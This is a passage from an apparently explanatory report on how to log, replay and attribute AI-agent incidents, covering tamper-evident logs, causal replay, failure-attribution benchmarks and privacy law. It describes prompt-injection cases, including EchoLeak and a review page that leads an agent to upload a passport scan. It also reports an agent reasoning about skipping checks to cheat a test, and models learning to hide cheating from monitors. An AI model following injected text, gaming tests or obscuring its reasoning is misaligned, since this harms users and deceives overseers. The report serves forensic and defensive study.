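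*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a small open-source program that keeps a hash-chained log for an agent. Its developer, Brian Kuan, proposes giving the latest hash and the number of entries to a witness. If the deployer later deletes an embarrassing day's entries and rebuilds the chain, the hash will not match the witness's copy, and usually the number won't either. A witness run by the deployer proves nothing to a customer. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a witness service, and says most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying the program out.

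*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's permissions from a separate machine and keeps the log there. An agent that takes over its own machine can't reach this log, but an administrator of the separate machine could rewrite all of it. The system therefore makes its latest hash available for storage elsewhere, so that someone can detect a complete rewrite, which is possible only by comparing the log with an outside copy of the hash.

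Log entries can be altered or deleted without detection until the next hash is published. Bindschaedler and colleagues group entries into batches and publish one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. The table gives their estimates for publishing hashes that cover 100,000 entries, logged at one per second. "Cheaper network" means a network that bundles transactions before recording them on Ethereum, a large public blockchain.

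| Entries per batch | Longest exposure | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The cost estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices, so real costs will vary. In the tests, only comparison with the published hashes exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

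A blockchain is most useful when two companies in a dispute never agreed on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have agreed on one. With any witness, the deployer still has to keep the log entries, because the published hash alone proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

Companies can also act as witnesses for each other. Schneier and Kelsey describe two machines that exchange their latest log hashes, with each recording the other's hash in its own log. If the travel firm's agent and the booking service did this, neither company could change entries made before the exchange without contradicting the other's log, unless they worked together.

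### Receipts signed by the service

A witness can show that the deployer hasn't changed its log, but not that the log was accurate when it was written. The service that the agent contacted can better confirm what happened. The form host gave the agent the receipt number K-5521, but without the host's records, nobody could tell whether the firm had made that number up.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes signed receipts because the software that misbehaves is often the same software that records the behaviour. This is true of a compromised scaffold. It is less true of a prompt injection, which deceives the model but may leave the scaffold's log intact. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works like this:

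1. The agent gives the service an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log.
5. The owner uses the token to find the receipts, then checks the signatures and decrypts them.

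A receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, the service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check it. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times don't include sending the receipt over the internet.

A valid receipt proves that someone with the service's key vouched for the interaction. The deployer can't forge the receipt, and deleting its own log doesn't remove it. But the service could lie, or help the deployer invent an interaction. The receipt contains only hashes of the data, so the owner still needs a copy of the data to show what the agent sent.

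Receipts don't solve the problem of missing entries either. An agent that contacts only services that don't issue receipts leaves none, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. The public log might also return only ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services submit each receipt to several independent logs. Figuera also suggests that chosen services send regular signed messages, so that a missing message would reveal interference, but admits that the deployer could block those too.

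The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, and suggests that regulators could require receipts, that payment systems could pay only services that issue them, or that customers might pay more for services they can check. Certificate Transparency offered a stronger incentive, because its designers expected browsers to reject certificates that weren't in a public log. Large deployers could put similar pressure on services by having their agents buy only from those that issue receipts.

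That might persuade the booking service in the passport case, but it would be little help with the form, which accepts uploads without a token, or with a thief, who has good reason not to sign for the passport.

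## Whether the interaction caused the harm

Even a signed receipt from the form host would prove only that the passport scan arrived. To conclude that the upload led to the fraudulent loan, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. The agent contacted the third party.
2. The contact came before the harm.
3. The harm would not have happened without the contact.
4. No other route explains the harm.

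In the passport case, the logs establish the contact and the order of events, since the agent uploaded the scan on Monday and the loan application came on Thursday. But if the travel firm had emailed the same scan to the client's hotel a month earlier, a thief could have taken it from the hotel's mailbox instead. The agent's log could not rule this out, and the image in the loan application would be identical either way.

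Or the thief may have used the form's copy of the scan, but would have bought the hotel's copy if the form's had been unavailable. The form's copy would then have led to the loan, but the loan would have happened without it. Unless the law lets a court presume causation, the investigator needs evidence from outside the agent's log, such as the form host's record of who downloaded the scan.

Comparing how often exposed and unexposed people suffer the harm can also help show whether the interaction caused it. Suppose 12% of the people whose scans reached the form suffered loan fraud within a month, compared with 1% of hotel guests who never used it. If a fraction *f* of the exposed group and a fraction *b* of an otherwise similar unexposed group suffer the harm, the exposure accounts for about (*f* − *b*)/*f* of the harm in the exposed group. In this example, that is 11/12, or about 92%. This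 is an average across the group, so the client's fraud could still be among the 8% of cases with another cause.

Why the agent sent the scan is a separate question. The agent's log is much more useful for answering it, because many of the possible causes left traces in the run.

### System, context and cognitive error

Ezell and colleagues treat their three kinds of cause as a chain. A cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it arises from how developers built the agent and from the conditions it met. They divide each kind further:

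- System factors include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffold.
- Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- Cognitive errors include failing to notice an input, misunderstanding it, choosing badly and carrying out a choice incorrectly.

Even the developer can find it hard to identify system factors. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

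EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an investigator can learn from public information. Pustozerova and colleagues list it as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker's email contained hidden instructions that worked without any action by the user. The table summarises Ezell and colleagues' analysis.

| Kind of cause | What public information settled | What investigators still needed |
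|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffold neither filtered the malicious input nor stopped the data from leaving | Documentation and change logs for the defences and the later patch |
| Context | An attacker could put instructions in an inbox that Copilot read | The email as Copilot received it |
| Cognitive error | Copilot followed the instructions | Intermediate prompts, reasoning traces and outputs |

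The missing log entries matter most for identifying the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might fix the first problem but probably not the second. Without those entries, outsiders couldn't judge whether Microsoft's patch addressed the cause.

### Rerunning the agent without the suspect page

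To test whether the review page caused the upload, an investigator can use counterfactual replay, which means restoring the run to the moment before the suspect input, changing only that input, and letting the agent continue. Reading the log may not be enough because, as *AgentSentry* (2026) explains, the same action may be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or the result of outside text. The upload could have been legitimate, for example, because some hotels ask for passports.

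*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software for such tests. The software can replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation, force an action, swap the model or let the same model choose again. In the passport case, the investigator would replace the review page with a copy that leaves out the request for passports.

For this to work, someone must have stored the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the full conversation up to that point, the model's version and settings, and every tool's output. The investigator also needs access to the same model, which the provider may have retired. OpenClaw, for example, doesn't permanently store the exact input to the model, so its runs would be hard to restore exactly.

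The replay needs simulated tools, because real ones could send the client's passport to the form a second time. Saved replies can stand in for the websites, but only for requests the agent made in the original run. With the passport request removed, the agent might open another hotel page that nobody saved, and the live version may have changed since Monday. From then on, the replay no longer reproduces Monday's conditions.

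#### Randomness and repeated runs

Language models generate text partly at random, so a single rerun is weak evidence of whether the interaction caused the harm. Shah notes that the output of hosted models varies even at settings meant to remove this randomness, because of how the provider's computers round numbers and group requests.

Suppose the agent uploads the scan in 18 of 20 reruns with the original page, and in 1 of 20 with the request for passports removed. The 95% confidence intervals are 70% to 97% and 1% to 24%, calculated by a method that Shah also uses. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. By the formula above, the request accounts for (90 − 5)/90, or about 94%, of the uploads that occur with the original page.

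The reruns with the original page are needed for comparison because the agent may succeed on a rerun by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if any of several proposed replacements makes the failed run succeed. If the agent would succeed in 20% of reruns with nothing changed, trying five replacements would produce at least one success 67% of the time, even for a step that had nothing to do with the failure.

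Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid this problem by taking the agent's success rate after a correction and subtracting its success rate when it repeats its original action. They asked 13 models to find and correct one mistake in each of 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office, and let the agent continue five times from each correction. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but there were five runs that no model could repair. The score measures whether a correction works, so a model can also raise its score by repairing the damage at a later step than the one that caused it.

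The replacement text also needs care, because simply deleting a page shortens the conversation, which might itself change the agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, suggest using harmless text of the same length as a control. They also suggest keeping the words but changing their apparent source. For example, the investigator could test whether the agent would treat the passport request differently if it appeared to come from the employee.

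#### Restoring the wrong state

A replay can start from the wrong state without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. For all 24, the restored copies behaved identically to each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed script instead of a model, so it doesn't show how often such errors would change an agent's decisions.

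Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original outputs, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without this reset were minor differences in printed text, such as login expiry times. In one case, though, two replays received the same response to a password-reset request but left different data in the database. Investigators should therefore compare stored data as well as responses.

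#### Several causes in one run

When an agent is rerun from an early step, every later step may also go differently, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which letting the model choose again still changes the outcome. In one of Shah's examples, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The decision is the responsible step, since issuing the refund only carries it out.

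Some causes work only together. If the passport upload required both the request on the page and the lack of a filter in the scaffold, removing either would prevent it. Each would then seem 100% responsible, for a total of 200%. Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, which average the effect of each step over different combinations of the others. In a synthetic test with two equal causes and one irrelevant step, the method gave the causes 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about 0. Shah's published tests of accuracy all use synthetic cases.

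### Finding the responsible step automatically

Most automated methods only read the finished log. The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts judged from the logs which mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took about 27 minutes of work per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

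The best methods in that study identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Results have improved a lot since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent turns the log into a diagram of which steps used earlier results, and another follows the diagram back from the failure, checking the original log as it goes. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also maps how steps depend on each other. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a much simpler program to rank steps by their wording.

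The table shows how often each method found the exact step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original results for the two parts of Who&When.

| Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | Zhang and colleagues | 25.5% |
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | Bakish and colleagues | 55.2% |
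| Who&When, hand-designed system | Zhang and colleagues | 8.8% |
| Who&When, hand-designed system | Bakish and colleagues | 29.3% |
| Who&When, all 184 | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 6,257 text runs | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |

Much of the progress comes from better models. Working from the plain log, Claude Opus 5 found 46.4% of the steps on the automatically designed systems, and Bakish and colleagues' method raised this to 55.2%. Over both parts of Who&When, their results come to about 47%, below Deng and colleagues' 52.7%.

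#### Why high scores may not carry over

The very high scores are on Who&When Pro, which contains artificial failures. Its creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This gives much firmer evidence of the cause than expert judgement does, but the inserted errors can be unusually easy to spot.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed this with 311 of the runs, all from one type of agent. A simple classifier that read each step separately picked the right step every time. In all but one of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs found nearly every error, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

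The drop from 90.9% to 27.1% that Duan and colleagues report is a better warning for investigators than either figure alone, because real incidents are natural failures and there may be no labelled examples from the same agent to train on.

Even people don't always agree on which step caused a failure. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators independently examined each failed run. Their agreement was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

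The answer also depends on the definition. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a checker that misses an error it was supposed to catch, because the run could still have recovered. If an employee had approved the passport upload without looking, the approval would be to blame under that definition, while under others it might be the agent's decision to follow the review page.

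#### Better logs give better answers

Chen and colleagues tested a log-reading agent on the 220 natural failures in their benchmark, TraceElephant. It found 17% of the responsible steps from the agents' outputs alone, 30% when it also had the inputs and descriptions of the system, and 33% when it could also rerun parts of the system. They also estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark from outputs alone. Storing full inputs therefore seems more valuable than building a replay system, at least with the methods they tested.

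An investigation often starts from a complaint, and *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the complaint to guide the search. The method links the complaint to earlier steps, then has a model judge which imagined correction would have resolved it. The paper reports relative improvements of 36.6% and 13.5% over the best earlier methods tested on the two parts of Who&When. The method needs no replay, but the model's judgement about what would have happened is still a guess. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. For now, these tools are more useful for suggesting which steps to check than for deciding who was responsible.

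### Tracing a prompt injection to its source

An investigator who suspects a prompt injection needs to find which text caused the action. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a simple test that removes each text from the model's input in turn and measures how much less likely the output becomes. For example, if removing a review page makes an upload much less likely, the page is a likely cause.

This test can fail when several texts contain the same instruction. If two review pages both asked for passports, removing only one might have almost no effect. *TracLLM* also describes the reverse test, which gives the model each text alone and could identify both pages. Both tests need the probability that the model assigns to its output, which some providers don't supply. *AttnTrace* (2025) applies the same kind of tracing to an AI-written review and finds the hidden instruction that made the review positive.

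Injected text may appear in an agent's log many steps before the harmful action, or in an earlier session. *AgentTracer* (2026) follows the connections between tool calls back to the point where the agent began to depart from its task. If the connections lead to a stored memory, the method can search older logs for the tool call that wrote it. It found the entry point in more than 85% of 45 reproduced attacks that spanned more than one session. The researchers called this test exploratory and left it out of their formal evaluation.

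### Reasoning traces as evidence of why the agent acted

*AgentTracer* works less well without reasoning traces, which help connect what an agent read to what it did next. A trace may contain a false assumption or an explicit plan. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote about skipping the checks on its code to cheat in a test. They also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action.

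Training can make this problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which found that strongly penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the behaviour. Someone who reads only the reasoning might then wrongly conclude that the cheating has stopped.

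An investigator should therefore find out whether the developer penalised the content of reasoning traces during training. If it did, a trace that doesn't mention the review page would be weaker evidence that the page had no influence. Even without such a penalty, a model's trace can omit something that affected the model.

Traces are still well worth keeping. Xu and Gao asked three models to find the faulty step in the same 311 runs with and without the written reasoning. Removing it lowered their accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points, from under 60%. The inserted errors may exaggerate this benefit, but the models kept most of their accuracy when the researchers moved the point where the reasoning stopped. In a more realistic example, METR's review of the Hugging Face attack, the agents' reasoning pointed to a different motive from the one Hugging Face had inferred from their commands.

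Traces can also suggest what to test in a replay. If the travel agent wrote that the hotel required a passport, the investigator could remove that requirement from the review page and see whether the agent still uploads the scan. If it wrote that the employee had asked for the upload, the investigator should first check the employee's messages. A replay could then test whether clearer instructions would have prevented the mistake.

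## Privacy and how long logs are kept

An investigator needs the whole conversation and every tool's output to rerun the travel firm's agent without the suspect page. These records also contain the most private information, much of it about people who never used the agent.

### Whose information a log holds

The table shows what a full log of the passport run could contain.

| Whose information | Examples |
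|---|---|
| The client | Passport scan, email address, travel dates |
| The employee | Instructions to the agent, working hours, how carefully they check its work |
| People in the firm's files and mail | Names of other travellers that came up while the agent looked for the scan |
| People on web pages | Names, photographs and holiday stories of guests who wrote hotel reviews |
| Other companies | The booking service's prices for the firm, the hotel's messages |

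Of these people, only the employee chose to use the agent, and perhaps only because the job required it. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns in its February 2026 guide *Agentic artificial intelligence* that logs can even hold data about people unconnected with the task. It also points out that one model may serve several tasks. If the travel firm uses the same model for bookings, staff records and complaints, the model provider's log may combine information that the firm keeps in separate departments.

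A personal agent's log can be more revealing still. ICO's *AI'll get that* (2026), an announcement by the UK's data protection regulator, expects such agents to pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances. An invented day might look like this:

- 07:10: reads a message from a child's school
- 08:30: renews a prescription
- 12:15: moves savings to cover the rent
- 18:40: compares divorce lawyers
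- 22:05: books a hotel room for one

An agent's log brings together events that would otherwise be recorded separately, such as a prescription at a pharmacy and a transfer at a bank, and it keeps them in order with the user's reasons in their own words. The reasoning trace may add guesses about the user, such as that they are leaving their partner. Chan and colleagues conclude that if agents take over many human activities, information about the agents might amount to information about their users. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people because so much of their activity passes through the deployer.

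In its guide, the AEPD distinguishes harms that might happen, such as theft of a log, from effects that are certain. A log that records everything a person does through an agent reduces that person's privacy even if nobody steals it. The AEPD calls the extreme case "hyper-surveillance". The guide also recommends detailed logs, because without them a company can't show what its agent did with people's data.

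### Applying the GDPR to the passport case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the EU, and the UK has its own version with much the same principles. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The AEPD suggests working out who is responsible by imagining that an office assistant or an outside travel agency did the agent's job. A travel firm would be responsible for notes its assistant kept on a client, so it is also responsible for the log of an agent that does the assistant's job. The model provider is usually a processor, which handles the data on the firm's behalf, unless it also uses the data for its own purposes.

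The ICO takes the same view of responsibility in its January 2026 report on agents. The report describes the regulator's early thinking and isn't formal guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*). The GDPR generally doesn't apply to people who run an agent at home purely for their own affairs, but it does apply to the companies whose services they use.

#### Legal basis and purpose

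Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. The travel firm has one for changing the client's booking, because it needs her data to carry out their contract. The upload to the stranger's form probably had no legal basis. The log needs a separate basis. The AEPD accepts a company's legitimate interest in cybersecurity if the processing really serves that purpose and is necessary and proportionate. In general, a company that relies on legitimate interest must also weigh it against the rights of the people concerned. A log that could help the client find out where her passport went seems easy to defend on this test.

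Keeping some log entries requires more than a legitimate interest. A request for a wheelchair-accessible room can reveal a health condition, and a meal order can reveal a person's religion. The GDPR prohibits using such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. An agent can easily log this data by accident, and the ICO lists its unintended use or inference among the new risks of agents.

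Purpose limitation means that the firm must state why it keeps the log and can't later use it for an incompatible purpose. "Investigating security incidents and complaints about our agent" is specific enough, while "supporting our AI services" is probably too vague. The ICO warns that companies may define their purposes too broadly because an agent's tasks are open-ended. If the firm kept the log for security, it would need a separate justification for using it to rank employees by speed or to train a model.

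#### How much to keep, and for how long

Data minimisation limits the log to what its purpose requires. The AEPD gives the example of a company that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Downloading the list would put every other guest in the log, so limiting what an agent reads is one of the best ways to limit what its log contains.

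The log needs only a hash of the passport scan. The review page may change, so the firm has a good reason to keep a full copy of it, even though the copy includes strangers' names.

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, the firm may keep personal data only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR sets no number of days, so the firm has to choose a period, justify it, and tell people either the period or how it decides on one. The AEPD recommends separate periods for different kinds of data and different parts of the agent. The firm might therefore keep the record of the upload longer than the hotel reviews the agent read beforehand.

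#### Access and erasure

The client can ask the firm for a copy of her data and the names of those who received it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can normally demand the actual names, rather than categories such as "business partners". The firm has a month to answer, or up to three for a complicated request. The client had no reason to ask in April, but if she had, the firm would have had to name the form host, perhaps before she knew about the loan.

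Employees also appear in logs, and their privacy limits what the firm must disclose. Another 2023 ruling concerned a Finnish bank's records of who had looked at a customer's data. The court held that the customer could learn when and why staff had looked, but normally not who they were.

To answer such requests, the firm must be able to find the entries about a person. Finding them is harder than searching a customer database, because the client's name might appear in a screenshot, a file name or a sub-agent's summary. The AEPD wants companies to design their logs from the start to make such searches possible.

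Suppose the client is worried about her privacy and asks the firm in May to delete everything it has about her. The deletion might destroy evidence she will need in September. The GDPR lets the firm refuse to the extent that it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If the firm already knows about the upload, this exception would probably cover the relevant entries. A vague possibility of a lawsuit would be a weak reason to keep every client's passport indefinitely.

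If the firm no longer needs the client's data but she needs it for a legal claim, she also has the right to require the firm to store it and do almost nothing else with it. This works only if she asks before the firm deletes the log.

### Laws that require logs

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum time for keeping some logs. Article 12, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. As Pustozerova and colleagues note, the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, writes to memory or delegation. A company might therefore comply with a log that leaves out the address of the passport form.

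Article 19 applies to providers, which in the Act means the companies that put AI systems on the market. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, they must keep any logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The words "under their control" matter for agents because, if a model provider fetches web pages on its own servers, the deployer has no log of this to keep.

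None of these duties applies yet. The amended *Article 113* postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as machinery and medical devices. The amending regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the postponement was partly due to the late preparation of technical standards meant to help companies comply.

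Pustozerova and colleagues write that the duty to report serious incidents has applied to providers of high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. Providers may therefore have to report an incident before the law requires them to keep the logs that would explain it. It isn't clear how this will work, because the amendment also postpones most of the rules on which systems are high-risk.

#### Agents outside the rules

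The logging duties will not cover most everyday agents, even after 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as Annex III uses. Normally, an agent that ranks job applicants would be covered, but one that books hotels, writes code or answers email would not. In the passport case, the lender would have to keep logs if it used AI to assess the borrower's creditworthiness, but the travel firm would have no such duty for the agent that sent the passport to a stranger.

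The product route is unlikely to cover the travel agent either. AI in a product can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component, but under the European Union's amendment, systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience don't count as safety components. People who use an agent privately also have no logging duty, because the Act doesn't count them as deployers. The agents in the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't have been covered either, since they were taking cybersecurity tests.

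For some of these agents, a regulator could fill the gap by ordering the company to keep logs. The amended Act lets the European Union's AI Office require a company to retain any data needed to check its compliance. This power covers most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. A company that ignores such an order can be fined. But an order can't recover a log the company has already deleted, and its purpose is to enforce the Act rather than to help a victim find a thief.

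#### China and the United States

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This applies whether or not AI was involved, and however risky the AI was. A network log could show that the travel firm's computers had connected to the form host, but it probably wouldn't show that an agent had sent a passport.

US duties depend more on the industry. Brokers must keep business communications for at least three years, presumably including messages that an agent writes to customers. Chan and colleagues also cite the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets. It collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A law on agents could likewise require fuller records only above a threshold, such as a number of payments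 a day.

### How long companies keep logs now

Model providers often keep customers' data for much less than six months. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It could also keep data longer if the law required it. These periods may have changed since, and they don't apply to logs that deployers keep.

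Keeping flagged conversations longer is a reasonable way to catch users who misuse a model. It would have done little to help the travel firm's client, because nothing in the run looked like a customer breaking the rules. The provider would have deleted its copy of the run on schedule unless a monitor had recognised the prompt injection within 30 days.

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider normally doesn't store their data. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered these only to customers they had approved. Ezell and colleagues suggest that strict approval could reduce misuse, which would partly make up for the missing logs. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that Google's "no-logging" option still kept logs for 72 hours. They also note that some cloud companies offer such options only if they can monitor requests for abuse in real time.

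Zero data retention by the model provider doesn't stop the deployer from keeping its own log. The AEPD recommends a similar arrangement, in which a model that serves several tasks records only the origin and type of each request, and the company keeps the content in a separate log for each task. This keeps the model's log from accumulating everybody's data. For an investigator, the main drawback of zero retention is that there is no second copy. If the travel firm altered its log, the provider would have no record of the conversation to compare it with.

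Keeping logs for thirty days would have been enough to connect the July attack to OpenAI's agents, but not to investigate Anthropic's January incident, which the company did not notice until August.

#### A harm that surfaces too late

Suppose the client in the passport case doesn't learn about the loan until a debt collector writes to her. The retention periods in this timeline are invented, except for the 30 days, which follows Anthropic's 2025 default.

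| Date in 2026 | Event | Records that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent uploads the passport scan | All |
| 5 March | Someone applies for a loan in the client's name | All |
| 1 April | The model provider deletes its copy after 30 days | Travel firm's log, form host's record |
| 31 May | The form host deletes its upload record after 90 days | Travel firm's log |
| 2 September | The travel firm deletes its log after six months | None |
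| 14 September | The debt collector's letter arrives | None |

The client is 12 days too late, although the travel firm kept its log for as long as the AI Act would require of a high-risk system. If the firm had kept the log for a year, she could have learned that her passport was sent to the form. She still might not have learned who downloaded it, because the form host had deleted its record in May, and keeping one company's log longer does not preserve another company's records.

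To estimate how much longer retention would help, suppose that half of such victims find out within four months, and that those who haven't found out yet always have the same chance of doing so in the next month. The share who find out within *t* months is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/4). A log kept for one month would still exist when 16% of victims found out, compared with 65% for six months, 88% for a year and 98% for two years. Keeping logs for a second year therefore helps about one more victim in ten, but doubles the data the company holds about everybody. The real delays may be quite different, but the benefit of each extra month will usually shrink in a similar way.

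Some harms take longer than two years to notice. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens and interviews applicants and makes a company's hiring decisions. If the agent is biased, the worst effects may become visible only when somebody compares hiring at many companies. Chan and colleagues also point out that an agent's effects can outlast the agent, so it may be too early to delete its log when it shuts down.

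### The surveillance objection

Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers might use agents' logs for excessive surveillance. The logs would hold years of ordinary people's activity so that investigators could look into the few cases that go wrong. An employer could later use a log created for tracing prompt injections to find out who had contacted a trade union.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in its 2014 *Digital Rights Ireland* ruling. A 2006 directive had required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The records covered who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court found that even this could reveal a great deal about people's private lives, and it declared the directive invalid. It had several objections:

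- The directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime.
- It set no objective limits on which officials could see the data, and didn't require a court or other independent body to approve access.
- It set the retention period without distinguishing between kinds of data according to their usefulness.
- It didn't protect the data well enough against abuse, or require companies to keep it in the EU.

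An agent's full log is more intrusive than those phone records because it includes content. But the ruling concerned a law that forced companies to keep data on nearly the whole population for the authorities. The ruling doesn't prevent the travel firm from keeping a limited log of its own agent for security. The AI Act's six-month rule also seems much easier to defend, since it covers only high-risk systems and allows for exceptions under data protection law. A law that required every deployer to keep complete logs for the police would be much more like the 2006 directive.

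In later cases, the court accepted narrower measures. For example, governments may order companies to keep data about particular groups or places, or to keep everybody's network addresses for a limited time, under strict conditions. This suggests that a duty to keep only a few fields that help with tracing would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a duty to keep everything.

The United States has gone further in one industry, securities trading. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that records every order for US-listed shares and options from origin to completion or cancellation. Regulators no longer have to collect records from many brokers and match the entries themselves. Someone tracing an AI agent faces the same problem.

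Critics have challenged the database in court as mass surveillance of investors. The Commission dropped Social Security numbers from it in 2020, and in 2025 stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for most individual customers. Each customer still has a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades and ask the broker for the name if they need it, though this takes longer than finding the name in the database.

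A similar central database for agents would be hard to justify. Share orders are alike and concern one part of life, whereas an agent's log can contain a prescription, a love letter and a company's source code. It seems better to leave the logs with their holders and make them easier to match with one another.

### Designs that protect privacy

#### Less detail for lower risks

Chan and colleagues suggest that the amount of data a company collects should depend on the risk of the agent's activities. This spares most users from detailed logging, but it leaves little information when a seemingly harmless agent causes harm. An agent's risk can also change during a run. The travel agent's task became much more sensitive when it opened the passport scan, so increasing the level of detail at that moment would work better than setting a fixed level for the whole agent.

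#### Separate stores for metadata and content

A deployer can keep metadata, such as times, destinations and receipt numbers, for much longer than content. In the earlier storage example of a million runs a day, keeping everything for two years would take about 2,900 TB. Keeping everything for 30 days, and only metadata and fingerprints for two years, would take about 270 TB.

After the first month, an investigator could see that the agent had visited the review page and then uploaded a file, but not what instructions the page contained. For two years, the investigator could still find out where the passport went, but might not be able to find out why the agent sent it. Metadata can also expose private information. The address of a web search usually includes the search terms, and a list of visits to a cancer clinic's website is revealing even without the content of the pages.

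#### False names and one-time tokens

The AEPD recommends replacing users' names in logs with codes. Someone who steals the log then needs a separate list to link the codes to people. The coded data still counts as personal data for the firm, because the firm can reverse the replacement. The codes hinder tracing only a little if someone keeps the list for as long as the log.

The AEPD also suggests using one-time tokens when an agent signs in to outside services, so the services can't build a profile of the user. This hinders tracing more, because the deployer's and the service's records no longer share an account name. The deployer can still match the records if it logs which token it used for each request.

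#### Encryption with split keys

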